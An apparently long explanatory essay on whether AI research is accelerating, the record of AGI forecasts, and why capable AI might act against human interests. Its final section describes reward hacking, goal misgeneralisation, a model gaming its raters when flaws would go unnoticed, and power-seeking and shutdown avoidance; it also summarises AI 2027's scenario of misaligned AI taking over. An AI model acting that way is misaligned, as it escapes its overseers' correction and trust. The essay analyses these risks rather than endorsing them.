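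### What if experiments are the bottleneck?

Better chips also speed up AI research, but this feedback loop is slow because the chips have to be manufactured. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a company can use improved software in its research almost immediately. This is why most of the debate is about software alone. However, developers still have to test new software in experiments, which require compute.

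If a company with enough compute for 100 large experiments a month suddenly gained a million excellent AI researchers, they might choose better experiments or find ways to learn the same things from smaller ones. Economists would then call labour and compute substitutes, and an intelligence explosion would be possible. The researchers might instead spend most of their time waiting for compute, which would make the two complements. Extra researchers would then soon stop helping, and an explosion would be possible only under the very unusual assumption that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

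Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how far the companies shifted from people to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gives the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Their first estimate was 2.58, which indicates strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, which get more expensive each year. Under that assumption the estimate was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

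Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and no figures for research compute, their most important variable, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the years, so the question is still open.

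Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train however skilled its designers are. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments, so the development cycle could speed up too. A company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to save time instead of to build more capable models.

The loop might also not depend on software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one kind of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced infinite growth within six years, though that figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The more useful result is that several loops, each too weak to sustain an acceleration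 alone, can sustain one together. This held despite bottlenecks as long as automation spread fast enough, but much of the sceptics' doubt is about whether it would.

### How would an AI researcher know which ideas are good?

The growth model assumes that more research effort produces more real improvements. But a system can improve itself only if there is a reliable way to tell which changes help.

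Suppose that AI researchers propose 1,000 changes to a training method and 100 of them would help. A test that passes 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones accepts 90 good changes and 90 bad ones, so half of the accepted changes are worthless or harmful. If the easy ideas run out and only 10 in 1,000 would help, the same test accepts 9 good changes and 99 bad ones, so about 92% of the accepted changes are worthless or harmful. Errors in the test therefore do more harm as good ideas get harder to find, and producing ten times as many proposals doesn't reduce the share of bad changes among those accepted. In practice that share can be even higher, because systems that practise against a test learn to exploit its faults.

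Current tests have faults of this kind. METR's *Notes* describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software and automatic tests judge the fixes. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Choosing research directions is harder still. The Attack Surface, a newsletter that interviewed AI researchers about self-improvement, notes that there is no answer key for which hypotheses will prove promising, and even veterans can't reliably pick the important ones in advance.

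AI probably speeds up some parts of AI research far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes little time and computing power, as in making a finished model run faster. A program can time the new code in seconds, but to check a new model architecture properly, a company may have to train a large model with it. The gains from easily checked improvements can also be limited. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, further improvements can at most double its speed.

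The speed-up from using AI in AI research can be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The harvest speeds up at first, but then people have to pick the rest until someone builds a taller robot. An observer who saw only the first few weeks might expect the harvest to finish sooner than it will.

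### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed around 15 staff members.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which The Indian Express reports has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes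 newer, unreleased models.

METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would limit progress within 12 months, though their view changed several times as they learned more.

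Outsiders can check the measured acceleration much better than its cause. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

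Progress can also accelerate without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which people developed. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Growth in the years before may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like acceleration. The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, where feedback is good and AI research has most to gain. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and agents than Epoch AI's.

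However, METR had less reason to exaggerate the speed-up than Anthropic had to play it down. METR takes no payment for such work, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Most likely, development at Anthropic really did speed up and AI was a major cause, but the exact factor of two is much less certain.

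### Mixed signals from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, a month before METR's study came out, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

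The two companies may differ less than this suggests. Both describe AI mainly as an assistant. Google DeepMind's index may contain a different mix of tasks, and a true speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, would be easy to miss. But the result is a reason not to infer acceleration from the amount of code that AI writes.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If he meant any feedback from AI into AI research, his claim conflicts less with the October report than it seems to, although "major" is still hard to reconcile with "no significant speed-up". His remark deserves less weight than the October report because he made it in an interview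 about product releases, while the report rested on measurements.

OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of short research tasks without help. In November, the company also published a record of its pretraining loss on a fixed set of its own code. METR calculates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a gradual slowdown instead.

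More compute alone probably can't explain this. By the scaling law that follows from Toby Ord's figures, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take at least 37 times as much compute, and OpenAI's models achieved nearly all of that reduction within about a year. Better algorithms or better data must account for much of the improvement, unless OpenAI increased the size of its training runs by an exceptionally large amount.

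The starting point inflates the factor of seven, however, because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Training on data that resembles the company's code could also lower this loss more than it improves the model in general. And the record doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company doesn't think this has started.

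### How twelvefold productivity can mean twofold progress

In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 reported about half that. If these answers were accurate and progress depended only on productivity, Anthropic's progress would have become about 12 times as fast.

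METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and one of its own trials shows why. In early 2025, it studied 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of 2026 are much better, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

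Even an honest answer about how much AI speeds up someone's work can also overstate the value it adds. If an AI tool takes an hour to build a chart that would have taken 12 hours by hand, the work was 12 times as fast. But the chart may be worth only an hour of work, and without the tool, nobody might have made it. In a survey this spring, METR asked technical workers about speed and value separately, and they reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

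Tasks that AI barely helps with also limit the overall speedup. If AI makes 60% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged, the whole job becomes only 2.2 times as fast. Similarly, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that this implies an individual gain of somewhat more than twofold from coding agents.

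Even a true twelvefold increase in research labour wouldn't make progress 12 times as fast, because researchers share a limited supply of compute and duplicate one another's work. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, 12 times as many researchers would make software progress only 2.1 times as fast, while researchers who each thought 12 times as fast would make it 3.5 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast. So the polls and METR's twofold estimate don't really conflict, although their agreement in this model doesn't make the polls any more reliable.

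### Is the loop closing?

People still direct the research that AI is speeding up. METR heard at Anthropic that the gains come mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from people writing all the code, to people copying snippets from chatbots, to agents writing whole files. In a closed loop, AI would also choose the research directions, run the experiments, judge the results and train its own successor.

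In the growth model, doubling the software doubles the research labour if the loop is closed. But as long as people have to choose directions and check results, the supply of people limits the whole process, and software can improve a lot without research getting much faster. A twofold speed-up with people in charge is a change in k, and we can infer almost nothing about e from it.

The feedback can become self-sustaining before AI research is fully automated, though. METR had criticised an Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is while people are still involved. They calculated that progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if a company got at least 15% more research done for each point its best model gained on the Epoch Capabilities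 Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. Over that period Anthropic's staff reported at most a fourfold rise in productivity, which works out at 9% per point. The feedback therefore seemed too weak to sustain itself, especially since the fourfold figure is probably too high.

This is closer than it sounds. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the more recent estimate of sixfold is right and research inputs grow as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold drops to about 9%. The effect per point is also probably rising. Taken literally, the jump from sixfold to twelvefold productivity in Anthropic's polls would meet even the 15% threshold if the models gained no more than 4.5 points over the same period. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, that is about four months of progress. The polls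 are far too weak to show that the threshold has been met, but better measurements of the same kind could.

Cunningham and colleagues say companies would have to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, but the public version of its report leaves most of it out. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept speeding up while staff and compute stayed constant. This hasn't been tested, because no frontier company has held either constant.

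If the loop sustains itself, it may do so first in a narrow form. AI could improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and the well-specified tasks that improve algorithms, while improving slowly at managing people or choosing worthwhile research questions. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The gains could later broaden if such a system found an algorithm for learning efficiently from little feedback, which the slower skills require.

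## What do forecasters expect, and how good have their forecasts been?

Forecasts of AGI differ mainly because people disagree about what limits AI. Some think the main limit is the supply of good AI researchers, and expect very fast progress once AI can do their work. Others think it is how quickly hospitals, courts and factories can change, and expect decades of gradual adoption however capable the models become. Still others expect current methods to stall before they reach AGI.

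### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the best-known story of a rapid takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models speed up its own research:

- In early 2026, AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster.
- In January 2027, Agent-2, a model that never stops training, triples the pace. Chinese spies steal it the next month.
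- In March 2027, Agent-3 programs better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but progress is only about four times as fast as without AI, because experiments need compute and Agent-3 isn't good at choosing them.
- In September 2027, Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any person. With 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times as fast as people do, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

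OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. In one ending, the company continues because it fears China, and its AI systems eventually take over and kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down, retrains its models so that people can follow their reasoning, and keeps control.

*AI 2027* has AGI arrive in 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year, which isn't the same as expecting AGI by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and smaller amounts to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive until after 2029, if at all. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's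 timeline, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's own forecasters expected.

### How the same forecasters changed their minds

For most of the following year, the authors' dates moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 for years, but it moved to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the authors also graded their scenario and found that events were moving at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

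Then the dates began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

The August update also gives a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers at a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder around May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up in April,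 and the project derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from their answers. With those inputs, the same calculation gives January 2027, 16 months earlier, though both readings of the evidence are defensible.

METR's study of Anthropic moved the forecast dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that using AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar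 work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in models' "research taste", meaning the models' judgement about which experiments are worth running. They got late 2027 by extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of their own productivity. The project's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

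The methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on Anthropic's data. METR also said the total speed-up could be as low as 1.3. A measurement that had a prior probability below 4% is a reason to doubt the model, but also to doubt the measurement itself, especially when Anthropic has redacted the most important evidence for it. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR told readers the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. His lower figure seems more reasonable than the authors', because so much depends on one number.

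### A series of large steps

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to ASI that suggest a less abrupt path. If scaling slows, better methods or larger groups of agents may drive progress instead, and each route has its own bottlenecks. AI could then transform one field after another rather than all at once.

Company leaders describe something similar and give dates. OpenAI says it met its goal of an automated research "intern" in September 2026, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and gives reasons for doubting the forecast. As of December 2026, AI plausibly meets that standard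 only in mathematics, so the forecast will probably be wrong.

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, Observer reports. By October, OpenAI's agents could complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and people were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes. Amodei was right about the direction, but "most" and "from start to finish" were too strong.

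### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will bring change slowly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, and organisations often have to rearrange their work before they benefit much. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

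Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A brilliant system can do little harm if people don't give it money, passwords or control of machines. They infer that even if AI systems have bad goals, people will have many chances to prevent a disaster by auditing the systems, monitoring them and limiting their permissions. They worry more about accidents, misuse and inequality than about a rogue superintelligence. They would rather make society resilient to AI than restrict who can build it, because a restriction that fails leaves everyone unprepared.

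A weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. They reply that research also needs slow feedback from the real world. Their view of risk is most likely to be wrong if companies choose to hand over power to AI quickly, which competition gives them a reason to do.

In November 2025, the two of them and three members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". All five agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be one if it were deployed in the near future. Much of the dispute between the two sides is therefore about how soon strong AGI could exist.

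Economists tend to expect slow effects even from very capable AI. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected the share of working-age Americans in the labour force to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3%. The economists may know better than AI researchers how slowly firms change, or they may not have taken the scenario literally.

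### A plateau

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and others expect present methods to stall before AGI, arguing that more compute can't supply what current models lack. The view is common among academics. In a survey of 475 people for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Developers keep changing their approaches, so this result isn't quite a forecast of a plateau.

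GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025 turned out to be weak evidence about the trend in AI progress. Many people thought at the time that progress had reached a plateau. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent AGI was now effectively disproved. But over the next thirteen months, the longest time horizon grew from a few hours to about a working week. A single striking report of fast progress can be weak evidence too.

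### What surveys find

The largest recent survey with a precise definition of AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May. It defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they did, when.

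The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. Headlines tend to drop the condition. An 80% chance of AGI this century and an even chance of 2050 or earlier, given that it comes, make a 40% chance by 2050. The same sum gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert should think AGI more likely than not only at some point between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because the medians come from separate questions.)

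Although these experts expect AGI to arrive late, they think AI will probably have large effects before then. On average they give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it will matter more.

The panel is predicting its own future opinion, so the question's wording deserves care. The Forecasting Research Institute had already had to correct its account of an earlier question with a similar design, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. In surveys of this kind, small changes in wording can move the answer by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give an even chance that they could do every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the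 two dates should be almost the same.

Anthropic's "The AI expectations gap", published in October 2026, compares the expectations of the company's staff with those of the public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of 1,334 staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults. The staff also expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expect 28%. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the staff's median for the work of developing a new AI model is 95%.

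The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group think a current system can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect this by 2027, against 38% of the public, so the groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. Staff see unreleased models and have watched earlier ones improve, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also chose to work at a company built on the expectation of powerful AI, and many own part of it, which could bias their forecasts.

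The table shows how much the forecast date depends on the milestone. One row comes from forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers beat the best human team without AI | Lifland and colleagues | 2027 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI (a target) | March 2028 |
| 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2028 |
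| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2030 |
| Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Sentinel | 2031 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if this century |
| Every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

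The choice of milestone can explain why the same experts expect eight-hour software tasks in 2030 and AGI in 2050. But it can't explain why Sentinel's forecasters give a date about two decades earlier than the Institute's, because Sentinel's milestone is harder in most respects.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. AI solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years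 earlier than forecast. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026. Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

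One reason for the errors is that people extend percentages in a straight line. Todd now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Odds make the point clearer because they also account for the ceiling at 100%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% over 2025, so the odds of solving a problem doubled about five times. At the same pace, the score would have been about 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24% in December 2024, and a forecaster who started from there would have predicted only about 55%.

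"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of people interested in AI. The median respondent predicted that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The median forecast was somewhat low for computer use (60%, against an actual 72.6%) and clearly too low for the security benchmark Cybench (62%, against an actual 82%). Half of these respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do.

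The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite, since four of the five famous predictions it had settled by September were wrong. The wrong ones include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the Ledger seeks out the most prominent predictions, which are often the rashest. A forecast can also miss its deadline and still be close. In January 2026, for example, the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Todd advises assuming that what company leaders promise in six months will take six to 18 months, and most of these cases fit that rule.

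### Does success on benchmarks and revenue carry over to AGI dates?

In mathematics, the benchmarks were a good guide to real research. Todd had expected a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and finding new ideas, but the gap was small. This counts against people who dismissed benchmark scores as mere test-taking, including Marcus, who called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of such progress "pure fantasy".

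Mathematics is unusually easy to check, though, and much of the underestimation concerns such work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one forecaster's mistake. The forecaster had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. On random tasks from AI companies' daily work, they were only a third to a half as long as on METR's. Time horizons were therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on everyday ones.

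This makes it hard to correct AGI dates for past errors. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was roughly four times too slow. If the Institute's experts were wrong by the same factor, AGI would arrive in six years instead of 24, in 2032. But their definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many in which nobody can quickly check whether the work is good. Forecasters were much less wrong about the use of AI at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

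AI 2027 shows the same pattern. It was accurate about coding automation in early 2026, but it wrongly predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI developers together in mid-2026, and it overestimated public attention to AI. Its errors were worst where institutions had to react, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores that AI does useful work, because customers pay for that work. But $100 billion a year is less than 1% of what US employers spend on their staff, so it is weak evidence of whether AI could replace most of those workers. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute AI companies set aside for customers.

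Good short-term forecasts also don't necessarily show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In 2022, superforecasters and subject experts who disagreed sharply about the long-term danger of AI made predictions on many topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the short-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

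Some of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked. Most of Lifland and colleagues' methods will have failed if AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. Both forecasts assume that development continues at full speed, so if companies or governments slow it down, a missed date will not show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

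## Why might highly capable AI systems act against human interests?

AI systems that outperform the best human researchers may arrive in 2027 or decades later, and their effects will depend greatly on what they try to achieve. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. The usual argument that this could happen has four steps. First, training may give a system a different goal from the one its developers intended. Second, greater capability won't correct that goal. Third, many goals give a system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. Fourth, a capable enough system could succeed in doing both.

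The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up, as a capable system with the wrong goal might. The conclusion of a later summary, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, compares advanced AI to a second advanced species. Carlsmith finds suggestive, but far from airtight, the further argument some people make that a more intelligent AI would control our fate because our intelligence gives us control over the fate of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how people evolved, whereas developers shape AI systems through training.

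### Training can produce the wrong goal

In this argument, a system has a goal if it reliably chooses actions that it predicts will bring about a certain outcome. It can have a goal in this sense without having feelings, including hatred.

Developers can't simply write a goal into a frontier model, so they reward behaviour instead. One way this can go wrong is reward hacking, which happens when the reward measures the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head.

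The other problem, goal misgeneralisation, can arise even when the reward is right. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Opening a chest required a key, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake could also score well. In a new environment with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests.

Goal misgeneralisation is hard to prevent because rewards depend on what a system does, not why it does it. Suppose one version of a model aims to solve the user's problem and another aims to get a high rating from whoever checks its work. If the checkers catch every flaw during training, both versions behave identically and earn the same rewards. They behave differently only when the checkers would miss a flaw.

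Thorstad doubts that such errors could lead to catastrophe. A system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or enough weight to something else to outweigh that loss. He notes that known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and argues that broader training makes large errors less likely. His example is a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, the answer was no, because the plan would cause unnecessary harm.

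This is good evidence against the older worry that AI systems would follow instructions literally because they didn't understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about the systems' goals. A model whose only goal was high ratings would give the same answer, since raters prefer it. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that training tends to produce errors large enough for a catastrophe. Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that heavily penalising visible power-seeking during training would do much to prevent it.

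### Does intelligence bring kindness?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warned against relying on a very intelligent system to notice that its goal is bad and adopt a better one. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and by a final goal he means something an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could, for example, plan brilliantly in order to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

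Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't argue the point, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there may be moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a system might lack that kind of understanding and still plan better than people do.

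Carlsmith gives a simpler example, a chess program designed to lose. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing but doesn't give it the goal of winning. He adds that the atrocities committed by intelligent people are not a reassuring precedent. A better argument for expecting kindness is that intelligent agents cooperate because they benefit from it. That is often true when they are about equally strong. But as Bostrom points out, an agent that cooperates only for this reason will stop once it expects to do better by other means.

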